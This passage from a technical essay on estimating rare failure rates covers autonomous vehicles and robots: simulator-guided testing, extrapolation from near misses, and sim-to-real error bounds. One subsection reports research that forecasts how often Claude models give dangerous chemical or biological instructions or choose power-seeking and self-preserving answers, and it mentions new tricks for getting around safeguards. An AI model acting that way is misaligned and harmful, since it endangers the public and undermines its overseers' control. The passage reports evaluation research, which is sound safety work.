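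Liu and colleagues observed several kinds of crash on the track and describe them as consistent with the simulation, but they don't give a crash rate for the real car. To simplify the tests, they bypassed the software that interprets sensor data and told the car exactly where every other vehicle was. The tests could therefore reveal failures the simulator had missed if they came from the real brakes or steering, but not if they came from a camera failing to see a pedestrian. The researchers note that the platform can also add virtual cars to the camera images, which would test more of the system.

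In separate tests, a Tesla passed all ten staged cases, which used dummies of a car and a child and covered several levels of risk. Even if the cases had been a random sample from one group of scenarios, ten passes would show only that the failure rate in that group was below 26%, with 95% confidence.

### Using a simulator to choose real tests

A tester can also use the simulator to decide where real tests should be more frequent, without limiting them to simulated failures. Engineers have long used a similar method, multifidelity importance sampling, to combine a fast, rough computer model with a slow, accurate one. With track tests in place of the accurate model, it has three steps:

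1. Run the simulator on many scenarios and note where the system fails.
2. Choose a test distribution q(x) that favours those scenarios.
3. Stage n real tests drawn from q, and weight the results as in ordinary importance sampling.

The estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ R(x) f(x)/q(x),

where f(x) is again the frequency of scenario x in real use. As *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) explains, the accurate model still decides whether each case is a failure, so errors in the rough model don't bias the estimate. But q must not exclude any region that can occur in real use. A tester who stages only simulated failures breaks this rule, and the estimate then leaves out every missed failure.

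The mixture described earlier for simulated runs, which DNV calls a "defensive mixture", would avoid this. Suppose the developer can run 10,000 real tests and draws half from the simulated failures and half from normal use. A missed failure can only turn up in the second half, where each result has a weight of 2. Finding one would add 200 in a million to the estimated rate, 20 times the target. Finding none would only limit m to 3/5,000, or 600 in a million. The mixture therefore leaves fewer tests for finding missed failures than natural trials alone would.

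*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) aims to estimate failure rates with only hundreds of tests. Like prediction-powered inference, it uses them to correct the failure rate of a model that is easier to run than the tests. If that model is a simulator, the correction is the discrepancy, *m* − *a*, where *m* is the probability of a missed failure and *a* is the probability of a false alarm. Real tests staged where the simulator predicts failure are a very efficient way to measure *a*, but measuring *m* as efficiently would require knowing where the simulator misses failures.

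Other methods make better use of each result. In *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) adjust test results for overtaking scenarios by regression on only the variables that matter most. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) gives the behaviour of the main other vehicles at critical moments as an example of such variables, and describes the adjustment as a complement to choosing better scenarios. Like other control variates, the adjustment reduces the number of tests only as far as existing models can predict the outcomes.

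### The missed part

Staging simulated failures puts no limit on m, the part of the failure rate that the simulator misses. The hidden failures in the two-world proof are not on the list of simulated failures, so 40 or even 40,000 staged tests from that list would give the same results in both worlds. The developer still needs natural trials to limit m, and 10,000 of them can at best limit it to 300 in a million, far above the 9 that the target allows.

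A developer with some idea of where the missed failures are could stage tests there too. Suppose that they all lie in a region that makes up a share b of real use. If the tester draws k scenarios from that region in proportion to their frequency, and the car passes every test, the failure rate within the region is below about 3/k. The missed part is then below

3b/k.

To bring this down to 9 in a million, the developer needs the following number of tests without a failure:

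| Share of real use that could contain missed failures | Staged tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 33 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 333 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,333 |
| All of it | 333,333 |

With 10,000 tests, b can be at most 3%. The developer would need some other reason to believe that the remaining 97% of real use contains practically no missed failures.

### Tests near the simulated failure boundary

One natural place to stage real tests is just outside the simulated failure region. If the simulated brakes are slightly too strong, the virtual car will stop just short of a pedestrian whom the real car would hit. Suppose such simulated close calls make up 50 in every million scenarios. By the formula above, 100 staged tests of them without a failure would bound the rate of missed failures in this group at 1.5 per million scenarios.

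Engineers can already find the boundary between success and failure efficiently. *mfEGRA* (2019) builds a statistical model from several sources of information, such as a rough and an accurate simulator, and repeatedly chooses the next test that would best locate the boundary. It then calculates the failure rate from the statistical model. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) applied a simpler version to simulated robot arms that pick up and place objects. After 20,000 trials spread over the possible conditions, Kim ran 10,000 more where the success rate was between 30% and 70%. The chance that a model trained on the results would rank a random failure as riskier than a random success rose from 75% to 78%.

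In the track test with the pedestrian, the only missed failure came from a case whose settings were close to those of simulated failures. This fits the idea that missed failures lie near the boundary, but the simulated distance did not show that this case was riskier than the others simulated as safe. At 5.85 metres, it was larger than in one of the two cases that the researchers had chosen as clearly safe. It was also larger than in the other two cases near the boundary, and the real car passed all seven runs of those.

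Boundary tests work best when the simulator models the right causes of failure but gets the numbers slightly wrong, and are much less useful when it lacks the cause altogether. In the earlier example of a lidar that detects a ghost object, the simulator never produces the ghost object, so the virtual car drives on with plenty of room and the run looks far from failure. A developer who skips tests further from the boundary must assume that the gap between simulation and reality changes gradually from one scenario to the next and is never large enough to turn a comfortable pass into a crash.

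### Tests spread over all scenarios

The developer can spread some tests over the scenarios that the simulator rates as safe, rather than keeping them all near the boundary. In *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations*, Parashar, Garg and colleagues (2024) designed a method for finding failures that the simulator misses. They first used simulation to map the failures it could predict, then ran real trials in the supposedly safe area, favouring those in which the robot would move through a wide range of states. After fitting a statistical model to the results, they chose each new trial from the area that the model still rated as safe, as far as possible from earlier trials.

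Researchers tried this method on a robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, with 20 real trials, and on a small race car, with 30. They then compared the predictions with what happened in 20 further random tests of each robot. Simulation alone predicted 11% of the arm's failures and 36% of the car's. With the real trials added, these rose to 89% and 100%. The simulator did not model the limits of the arm's reach or the way the car slides sideways at speed. For the arm, the share of successes predicted correctly fell from 91% to 82%, so the method also added some false alarms.

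A few dozen trials were enough because the missed failures covered a large part of the possible scenarios, and only two numbers defined each scenario. For the car, these were its speed and the width of the curves it had to follow. If the missed failures had made up only 9 in a million of the possible scenarios, 30 trials would have had about a 1 in 4,000 chance of hitting one.

Spreading tests evenly over the possible conditions can still find failures with far fewer tests than sampling from the operational distribution. Suppose the car fails in most kinds of heavy fog, which make up 1% of the conditions in the tester's plan but only 9 in a million scenarios in real use. About 300 evenly spread tests would have a 95% chance of including such a case, while sampling from real use would take about 333,000 trials to reach the same chance. This is a good reason to stage unusual weather even if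 the simulator predicts no trouble.

But the guaranteed limit on m doesn't improve. The missed failures could just as well be in common conditions, such as a particular arrangement of cars on a sunny day, and evenly spread tests cover those conditions less often than natural trials do. Failures can also occupy a tiny part of the range of conditions. In simulation, Liu and colleagues found that Autoware could get stuck in a roundabout, but only when another car was in one particular relative position. When there are many conditions to vary, even 10,000 tests leave large gaps (the curse of dimensionality).

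Failures in several separate places cause similar difficulties. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) tests search methods on a mathematical function with six separate failure regions and a total failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Statistical models based on evenly spread points often missed some regions. A method that chose points adaptively found most of the failures, but the function is smooth, so values at nearby points give clues to where the failures are, which may not be true of driving software.

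### Searching in reality without the simulator

A tester could find failures that the simulator misses by searching directly on the real system. The tester would change the pedestrian's timing slightly, see whether the car came closer, and continue in that direction if it did. If the real brakes are weaker than the simulated ones, this search would find the resulting crashes. Parashar and colleagues did something similar once they had real data, since each new trial depended on the results of earlier ones.

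The main difficulty is the number of trials. Sohail and colleagues ran their noise search 30 times, with 1,000 steps each time. They considered a complete search on the physical rover too slow and costly, and potentially unsafe. At the pace of the pedestrian tests, one search of 1,000 runs would take 40 half-days, not counting equipment setup. Virtual traffic around a real car makes each run safer and removes some of the preparation, but the car still has to drive in real time.

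A search that finds a failure gives the developer something to fix, but a search that finds none doesn't put an upper bound on the failure rate. Dietrich and colleagues note that programs that search for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure region. To estimate a failure rate from the results, the tester needs to know how likely the search was to try each scenario, and every scenario must have had some chance of being tried. The limit on m again depends on how many tests were run where nobody expected a failure.

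A search also needs a measurement that worsens as the car gets closer to failing, such as its distance to the pedestrian. If a crash occurs only when two unrelated and individually harmless conditions coincide, the tester can't tell from earlier runs what to try next.

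## Extrapolating from near misses to failures

Besides guiding a search, a measurement that worsens as the car gets closer to failing can help estimate how often it fails. Suppose the developer records how close the car came to a pedestrian in every natural trial. Crashes may be too rare to appear, but the recorded data still show how quickly close calls become rarer as the distance shrinks. If that pattern continues down to a distance of zero, the developer can calculate a crash rate from trials that all ended safely.

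### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is the statistics of such patterns. Åsljung (2017), in *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory*, explains it with sea barriers. An engineer may have ten years of sea-level records but needs a barrier that will hold for a hundred, so they fit a curve to the highest recorded levels and extend it.

For cars, the tester needs a measure of danger that has a definite value at which a crash happens. The tester picks a high threshold on that measure, keeps only the trials that pass it, and fits a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution. Of the trials that pass the threshold, the share that go beyond it by more than y is

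(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ is the unit in which the curve measures distance beyond the threshold. The shape ξ describes how the tail bends:

- At a shape of zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further scale unit leaves about 37% of the remaining trials.
- With a negative shape, the trials thin out ever faster and stop altogether at a distance of −σ/ξ.
- With a positive shape, they thin out ever more slowly, so extreme events are more common.

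The formula has a mathematical justification: beyond a high enough threshold, the tails of most familiar distributions follow it closely, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) applies the theory to overtaking and contrasts it with the older practice of predicting crashes by multiplying the number of near misses by a fixed ratio. The newer method needs no crash records, but it assumes that the process is smooth enough to extrapolate to levels nobody has observed.

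### Three shapes and three failure rates

Suppose the real car comes within 1.4 metres of a pedestrian in 1 in 1,000 scenarios, and the scale is 20 centimetres. A crash then lies seven scale units beyond the threshold. The failure rate is 1 in 1,000 multiplied by the share of near misses that would go that far:

| Shape | Share that reach a crash | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.3¹⁰, or 1 in 170,000 | 6 in a billion |
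| 0 | e⁻⁷, or 1 in 1,100 | 0.9 in a million |
| 0.2 | 2.4⁻⁵, or 1 in 80 | 13 in a million |

The target is 10 in a million, so the car meets it comfortably under the first two shapes and misses it under the third. The highest rate is about 2,000 times the lowest.

The near misses look much alike in all three cases. Out of 100, about 35, 37 or 40 would come within 1.2 metres of the pedestrian, and only 3, 5 or 10 would be expected within 80 centimetres. With k near misses, the standard error of the estimated shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k. For 100 near misses and a shape near zero, that is 0.1, so the 95% range is about 0.2 either way. An estimate of zero is therefore compatible with a shape of 0.2, where the car fails to meet its target, and with −0.2, where the tail ends 40 centimetres short of the pedestrian and the car never crashes.

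Collecting 100 near misses takes about 100,000 natural trials. A developer who can run only 10,000 would see about ten near misses and could learn almost nothing about the shape from them. If the estimated shape is zero and the calculation also allows for uncertainty in the scale, bringing the 95% upper limit below the target takes roughly 170 near misses. Collecting those takes about 170,000 natural trials, compared with 300,000 without extrapolation.

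A lower threshold would provide more near misses. If the same curve already held for the closest 1 in 100 scenarios, about 60,000 trials would be enough. But the formula is an approximation for extremes, so a threshold that includes too much ordinary driving will bias the result. Testers usually look for the lowest threshold above which the estimated shape stays stable. In practice, this often relies on experience (Åsljung, 2022, *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*). Bai and Lam caution that such choices can affect both the estimate and the reliability of its stated uncertainty.

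The simulator could help estimate the shape of the tail. If near misses are as common in simulation as in reality, 100 million simulated scenarios contain about 100,000 of them, enough to determine the simulated shape to within 0.01. A developer who assumes that the real tail has the same shape only has to measure the frequency and scale of real near misses. That would take about 25 near misses, or 25,000 natural trials, less than a tenth of the original requirement. But the assumption is hard to test, because checking whether the two shapes agree takes as many real near misses as estimating the real shape directly.

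### Many small contributions or one extreme input

A simulator's inputs also have tails. The simulator draws delays, sensor errors and road friction from distributions that the developer fitted to real data, and those data contain few extreme values. Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, studied how much this lack of extreme values affects rare-event estimates. In their model, the rare event occurs when the sum of n independent inputs with the same distribution exceeds a limit.

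Imagine that a car's software runs ten processing steps before the car brakes, and the car crashes if the total delay is too long, which happens once in 100,000 scenarios. Suppose first that each delay follows an exponential distribution, which has a light tail, meaning very large values are extremely rare. A dangerous total then typically arises when the ten delays average about three times their usual length. About one delay in 20 is at least that long, so ordinary records contain plenty of examples.

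Now suppose the delays have a heavy tail, in which huge values are rare but not negligible. A dangerous total then almost always comes from one step that hangs while the other nine run normally. Any of the ten steps can hang, so each hangs about once in a million runs. A developer with 100,000 records of one step's delay will probably have none in which it hangs.

Huang and colleagues prove both halves of this contrast when the number of inputs, n, is large. If the inputs have light tails, cutting off their extremes hardly changes the estimated probability, provided the cut-off rises slowly with n. If they have power-law tails, a common kind of heavy tail, too low a cut-off makes the estimate miss almost all of the probability. The theorems lead to rough data requirements. For ten inputs and a failure probability p of 1 in 100,000, exponential inputs require about 330 records, while heavy-tailed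 inputs require comfortably more than n/p, which is a million here. If every trial supplies ten records, a million records take 100,000 trials, enough to expect one failure on average. When a single extreme input causes the failures, the developer therefore needs data on the same scale as observing them directly would require.

Their experimental results are consistent with this. With ten inputs and a probability of about 1 in 100,000, estimates from 1,000 light-tailed records were about as good as estimates from a million heavy-tailed ones. In a harder case, with 100 inputs and a probability of about 1 in 10 million, the middle half of the estimates from 10,000 light-tailed records fell within about 50% of the true probability. For two of the heavy-tailed distributions, most estimates were still close to zero with 100 million records.

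The bootstrap, the usual way to measure such errors, can hide the problem. The analyst draws many new samples from the existing records, repeats the calculation for each and uses the spread of the results as a confidence interval. If the records contain no step that hangs, none of the new samples will either. For light tails, Huang and colleagues found that 95% intervals included the true probability more than 90% of the time, even with 100 records, but the intervals were enormously wide. For a heavy-tailed distribution and a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the intervals missed the true probability far too often with fewer than 10 million records.

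Fitting a generalized Pareto tail to the inputs helped, but it introduced its own bias. With the curve fitted to the top 5% of the records, the share of intervals that included the true value fell from nearly 90% with 10,000 records to about 30% with 100,000 and zero with a million. The curve was slightly wrong for that distribution, and more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value. Fitting only the top 0.5% worked much better.

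Huang and colleagues recommend first estimating whether the tail is heavy, which they could usually detect with 10,000 records, and collecting more than n/p records if it is. A developer can use this to decide where real data are needed. Logs of ordinary driving may be nearly sufficient for small timing variations, while further data collection is better spent on inputs that can cause a crash by themselves, such as a camera that freezes. The developer can record frozen cameras without waiting for crashes. But the theorems cover independent inputs that add up, so they don't show that ordinary data are sufficient when glare and a wet road together cause the software to make an error.

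### Comparisons with recorded crashes

Extrapolation from near misses has been tested mostly on human drivers, because their crashes are common enough to check the predictions against. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, observed traffic at 12 junctions with traffic lights for eight hours each and predicted how often vehicles on crossing paths would collide. At seven of the junctions, the prediction fell within the range implied by historical crash records, but eight hours of observation left the predictions very uncertain. In a simulation experiment, three to six weeks of observation gave about the same precision as four years of crash counts, so the method could save years of data collection if the extrapolated curve is right.

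In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung predicted the rate of rear-end collisions from 250,000 kilometres of driving by human test drivers and found it reasonable compared with crash statistics. But the result depended on the threshold for counting an event as extreme. A curve fitted to only the few most extreme events made the drivers appear significantly safer than average. Åsljung attributes this to their training, which is plausible, but the comparison can't show whether the cause was their skill or an error in the curve.

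The result also depends on how danger is measured. Time to collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction. The brake threat number is the braking needed to avoid a collision divided by the braking available, so it reaches 1 when braking can no longer prevent the crash. Åsljung and Fredriksson, in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*, report that the choice of measure significantly affects the conclusions and that the brake threat number gave the more credible crash rates. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, have since used the brake threat number with field data from Volvo cars to estimate the average time between failures, with confidence intervals. *A cross-comparison of different extreme value modeling techniques* (2024) also found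 that how well single-measure models performed depended on the measure chosen.

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) tested near-miss extrapolation on simulated traffic. They simulated five junctions in Leeds for five hours each, using a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. They then fitted the generalized Pareto curve to the simulated near misses and compared the predicted crashes with three years of police records.

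Fitting each simulated hour separately and averaging the results put all five predictions within the 95% ranges from the records, but combining the five hours before fitting put only three within them. At one junction that averaged one recorded crash a year, the two procedures predicted 1.79 and 0.01 crashes a year from the same simulated traffic. The records were also a lenient test, because each junction had only one to eight crashes in three years. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five ranges.

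Counting the simulated crashes directly gave no correct predictions. Five hours of simulation produced no crashes at three junctions, one at a fourth and 27 at the fifth. The last two counts scale up to 1,752 and more than 47,000 crashes a year. Five hours is too short for a fair test of direct counting, since even one crash implies far too many a year, but the 27 crashes show that the simulated drivers sometimes crashed much too often. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from many real near misses but hardly any real crashes. If so, a simulator may be accurate enough about near misses to support an extrapolation even when its crashes are useless for prediction.

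The near misses must still be realistic. The researchers also tried two traditional traffic models, in which drivers follow fixed rules, but these produced only invalid predictions or predictions of zero. Earlier studies had succeeded with one of these models after adjusting it to data from the junctions they studied. Extrapolation therefore reduces the need for real crash data, but the simulator still needs real data on how near misses develop.

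Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating the Unseen*, argue more broadly for learning from near misses. They cite a large American study of everyday driving that recorded hundreds of crashes but thousands of near-crashes, and argue that models trained only on crashes waste most of the available information. They propose simulating how dangerous situations that ended safely would have turned out under slightly different circumstances.

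Li and colleagues consider near misses reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating crash rates. Many encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds end safely, and there is no agreed threshold below which an encounter counts as dangerous. They also object that extreme value theory relies on strong assumptions about the tail of the distribution that are hard to verify. Their alternative is to alter near misses and simulate the results. This has a similar weakness, because the simulator has to determine which altered near misses would have become crashes.

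Extrapolation may be more useful as a warning than as proof. In a simulated field test, Åsljung used it to monitor a fleet after deployment and withdraw software when its near misses predicted too many crashes. This stopped unsafe software much sooner than waiting for crashes would have. A false alarm delays the developer somewhat, and the method only has to work better than counting crashes.

### Failures with a different cause

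The main objection to extrapolation is that a failure may have a different cause from the near misses. The curve describes how close cars come to pedestrians when they brake a little late or misjudge a path. In the earlier proof, a ghost object makes the car brake hard in front of a lorry, and no number of measured distances to pedestrians would reveal that failure. The near misses would be the same in both worlds of that proof, so the extrapolated limit would be wrong in the world with the hidden failures.

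Defenders of the method can reply that the tester should choose a better measure. Åsljung recommends using one measure, or a small group of them, that captures closeness to failure from all causes. For example, a ghost object that appears only briefly might make the car brake briefly and sharply, and a tester who also measures the distance to the vehicle behind would record this as a near miss. The data would then contain a tail of near misses from this type of failure, which the tester could use to extrapolate.

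Extrapolating from near misses works if the failure produces enough of them. Suppose ghost objects cause dangerous braking in 20 scenarios in a million, and about 9 of those 20 end in a crash. In 100,000 natural trials, the tester would expect about 100 near misses with pedestrians and two cases of dangerous braking. A single curve fitted to all of them would mostly describe the near misses with pedestrians. To fit a separate curve for ghost objects to 100 cases, the tester would need about 5 million trials.

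Some failures may give no warning, since the car may pass safely in one scenario and crash in an almost identical one. For causes that the measure doesn't register, the developer still has to rely on the rule of three. The studies of human drivers mostly concern one type of crash each, such as rear-end collisions, where near misses and crashes plausibly share a cause. They are weaker evidence about all the ways a learned system can fail.

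### Rare behaviour in language models

A tester can measure how close a language model is to failure without guessing the cause. The same query can produce a different answer each time, so the tester can estimate its probability of producing a harmful answer, even if the first hundred answers are harmless. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. They use the highest values in a small evaluation to forecast the highest values among the much larger number of queries after release.

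Their method assumes that the tail follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard form in extreme value theory. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries exceeds, then −ln Q(n) falls by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if 1 in 100 queries has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000, then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Two more reductions by a third give 4.1, so about 1 query in 100,000 would produce the harmful answer at least once in 60 attempts on average. The researchers fit this trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation.

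They tested this on several of Anthropic's Claude models, with queries for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability when none in the evaluation had exceeded it. These forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones, was typically wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more, usually because it underestimated the tail.

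In another experiment, the researchers varied the instructions that gave the model a particular job, and forecast how likely it was to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast for the highest probability was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

This avoids part of the objection about causes, because the elicitation probability measures the harmful behaviour itself, whatever causes it. A car developer can't do the same on real roads, because nobody can replay one moment of traffic thousands of times. But the most dangerous queries after release could still be a kind the evaluation didn't include, such as a new trick for getting around the model's safeguards, and their elicitation probabilities might not follow the same line.

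Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation and the deployment draw queries from the same distribution, and they test only a change in the number of queries. They note that the distribution may shift as attackers adapt to the model and people start using it in new ways. Their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the evaluations, whereas real ones can involve billions of queries. The forecasts have no confidence limits, though the researchers suggest adding them. A developer who needs an upper bound has to know how wrong the forecast could be, and that depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the evaluation, because each line is fitted to only ten values.

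## Validating the simulator's parts and physics

An engineer who knows a car's speed and the grip of its tyres can calculate its stopping distance without testing that exact stop. Developers who trust a simulator usually rely on such knowledge. They have checked the brakes, the sensors and the equations of motion, and expect them to work in new scenarios as they did in the tests. This expectation contradicts the premise that the developer assumes nothing about untested scenarios. If the developer's knowledge is right, it can be used to bound the real failure rate without observing any real failures.

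### A limit on the error in every scenario

Let M_real(x) be the smallest clearance between the real car and any other road user in scenario x, and M_sim(x) the clearance in the simulated version. A crash is a clearance of zero. Suppose the developer knows that

|M_real(x) − M_sim(x)| ≤ 0.3 metres in every scenario x.

Wherever the real car crashes, the simulated clearance is then at most 0.3 metres, so

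p_real ≤ P(M_sim ≤ 0.3 metres).

Simulated runs alone are enough to estimate the right-hand side. If 400 of the 100 million simulated runs have a clearance of 0.3 metres or less, the estimate is 4 in a million, with a 95% upper limit of about 4.35 in a million, so the car meets its target of 10 in a million. Unlike conformance, the 0.3-metre limit allows no exceptions, so it rules out the second world of the earlier proof.

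For the argument to work, the simulator's error must be small as well as known with certainty. Raising the clearance threshold from zero to 0.3 metres raises the simulated frequency from 1 to 4 in a million. If the frequency keeps quadrupling every 0.3 metres, it reaches 10 in a million at half a metre, and a simulator with an error larger than that can't support the claim. In the pedestrian test described earlier, the real car once came 3.9 metres closer than the simulation predicted.

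Could physics supply a limit of 0.3 metres? A car braking from speed v needs a distance of

v²/(2μg)

to stop, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 50 km/h and a μ of 0.7, this is 14 metres. If μ is really 0.65, the car needs another 1.1 metres. To keep the error within 0.3 metres, the developer has to know μ to about 2%, and timing must be just as accurate, because the car covers 0.3 metres in 22 milliseconds.

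The formula follows from Newton's laws, which are well established at these speeds. The uncertain part is μ, which summarizes how the tire and the road interact. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) uses this distinction to argue that engineers can predict quantities they have never observed if the model rests on highly reliable theory, such as conservation laws, and if they test the less reliable models embedded in it and carry those models' uncertainty through to the prediction.

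### From a grid of tests to all scenarios

Where theory doesn't supply a limit, the developer can measure the error, but only in the scenarios tested. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that a finite set of samples can't prove that a model covers everything the real system may do. To fill in the scenarios between the tests, the developer needs to know how quickly the error can change. Let g(x) be the difference between the real and simulated clearance in scenario x. A Lipschitz constant is a number L such that

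|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for any two scenarios x and x′. If every scenario lies within a distance ε of a tested one, and the largest difference in the tests is g_max, then the difference is nowhere greater than

g_max + Lε.

Suppose that only the car's speed varies, and the developer stages the child's crossing at intervals of 10 km/h. Every speed in the range is then within 5 km/h of a tested one. If the largest difference in the tests is 0.2 metres, and the difference can change by at most 2 centimetres per km/h, then it is at most 0.2 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.3 metres at every speed in the range.

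The number of tests doesn't depend on the target failure rate. A grid fine enough to establish the 0.3 metres would work for a rate of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a billion, whereas the rule of three would require 300,000 natural trials for the first and 3 billion for the second. This is an advantage over every method that relies on observing failures or disagreements.

But the grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of six parameters make a million tests, more than three times the number of natural trials needed to confirm the running example's target without a simulator. A developer who can run only 10,000 tests can try just four values of each parameter, and the wider spacing increases the allowance Lε. Repeating each test, as in the pedestrian experiment, would require even more tests.

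### Simulation-gap functions and hardware tests

Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, turned this reasoning into a method for designing controllers. They compared a textbook model of a machine with a detailed simulator over a single time step from each state in a dense grid. They then fitted a formula that was at least as large as the difference at every grid point, and added Lε to cover the states in between. This gives a simulation-gap function, an upper limit on the error for each machine state and command. A controller that tolerates any error up to this limit should also work in the detailed simulator.

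In a pendulum test, the controller designed without the allowance let the pendulum leave its permitted range in the simulator, while the one designed with it kept the pendulum inside. Although the pendulum has only two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and the controller could choose from 25 commands, covering the states at the finest spacing takes at least 800,000 combinations of state and command. Reducing the spacing to a fifth lowered the largest error limit for the angular velocity from 0.203 to 0.056, but required about 25 times as many states.

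*Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025) replaced the formula with a neural network, which can fit more complicated errors. Collecting the data and training the network took about a day and a half for a small wheeled robot whose state is just its position on the floor. With the reported constants, the allowance for untested points is about 0.2, on top of at most 0.11 at the tested points. The total is about as far as the robot can travel in one time step.

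Both methods assume that the machine always responds the same way to the same command. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* drops that assumption. When researchers added random variation to the simulator, a controller from the 2024 method steered a wheeled robot into obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs. They repeated each grid test 1,000 times, bounded the average difference and designed a new controller, which had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The guarantee holds with about 96% probability, if the variance and the Lipschitz constants estimated from the data are right. It covers only the expected trajectory, the average over all the random variation, so individual runs can still hit an obstacle that the average path clears.

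All three studies use a detailed simulator in place of the real world. Their guarantees therefore apply to the gap between a simple model and a better one, and they leave measurements on real machines to future work.

Akella and colleagues measured real robots, and they needed no Lipschitz constant because they accepted an error limit that covers most cases. With 600 measurements of the small wheeled robots, they found a limit that covers at least 99.5% of time steps with 95% confidence, and a larger set of 2,400 measurements was consistent with it. For the four-legged robot, 100 measurements gave a limit that covers at least 97% of time steps. The controllers then succeeded in all 40 runs on the wheeled robots and all 10 on the four-legged one. On their own, these runs show only that the failure rates are below about 7% and 26%, respectively.

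The simulations behind those controllers drew a new random error at each step, with all directions equally likely. These errors partly cancel out over a run. A real error, such as a wheel that always slips the same way, can stay within the measured limit at each step and still push the robot further and further off course, so the real success rate could be lower than the simulated one.

### Why learned perception can make the error jump

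All the grid arguments require the error to change gradually, but learned perception can turn a very small change in the scenario into a large change in what the car does. Suppose the car brakes when its neural network detects a pedestrian with more than 50% confidence. As the sun sets, that confidence falls smoothly from 51% to 49%, and the car goes from stopping 2 metres short of the pedestrian to not braking at all.

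The real and the virtual car will rarely switch at exactly the same point. Suppose the real car loses sight of the child once the sun sinks to 8 degrees above the horizon, and the virtual car does so at 7.5 degrees. The simulator then predicts the right outcome at almost every sun angle, but between 7.5 and 8 degrees the real car hits the child while the virtual one stops 2 metres short. The error jumps from almost nothing to 2 metres and back within half a degree. No Lipschitz constant can bound a jump, and a grid of tests at every full degree could miss all of this interval except its edge.

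*Sim2Real-AD* (2026) gives a guarantee for transferring a learned driving policy from simulation to a real car, assuming that the policy has a Lipschitz constant. The paper supports this assumption by noting that networks with bounded weights and smooth activation functions have one, and that common training practices tend to limit it. This makes it plausible that a constant exists, but calculating a bound requires its value, and a value of a million would make the guarantee useless. Developers can enforce a chosen limit on a network's constant during training, as Sangeerth and Jagtap did with the network that represents their gap. That limit covers only the network, not the threshold applied to its output or how sunlight falls on a lens.

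Physical systems can also change behaviour abruptly, as when a tyre loses its grip or an object in a robot's hand sticks, slips or falls. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) builds models that enclose a robot's measured behaviour even when contact changes its dynamics. Engineers can do this because they know what contact is and roughly when it begins, so they can describe what happens before and after it. Nobody has a comparable list of the inputs at which a large perception network's output changes abruptly.

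### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The 2026 work on stochastic simulation gaps calls its Lipschitz assumption "not restrictive", because the constant can be estimated from data. The obvious estimate is the steepest change between any two tested scenarios. Apart from measurement noise, this estimate can't exceed the true maximum, but it can easily fall below it, which is the dangerous kind of error.

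*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) notes that data can support a lower confidence bound on a function's Lipschitz constant, but no upper bound unless the sample includes every point. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) reports that one standard estimate approaches the true constant as data accumulate, but doesn't exceed it with any finite sample. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) explains that in the worst case, the function is steepest at a single point, and the tester needs two samples close to that point, on opposite sides of it. The number of random samples needed for this grows exponentially with the number of variables. *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) proves minimum sample sizes for any estimation method.

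In the example with the child, suppose the camera mount vibrates between 43 and 44 km/h and blurs the image so badly that the real car doesn't brake. Tests at 40 and 50 km/h show nothing unusual, so the estimated constant stays at 2 centimetres per km/h, and the calculated error bound is still 0.3 metres at a speed where the real car hits the child. The test results, and therefore the estimate, are the same with or without the vibration, as in the two-world proof. Multiplying the estimate by a safety factor of ten helps only if the developer has reason to believe that ten is enough.

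Real data can enter such a bound in another way. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) limits a robot's expected safety cost in a new environment to

d + L × e(N).

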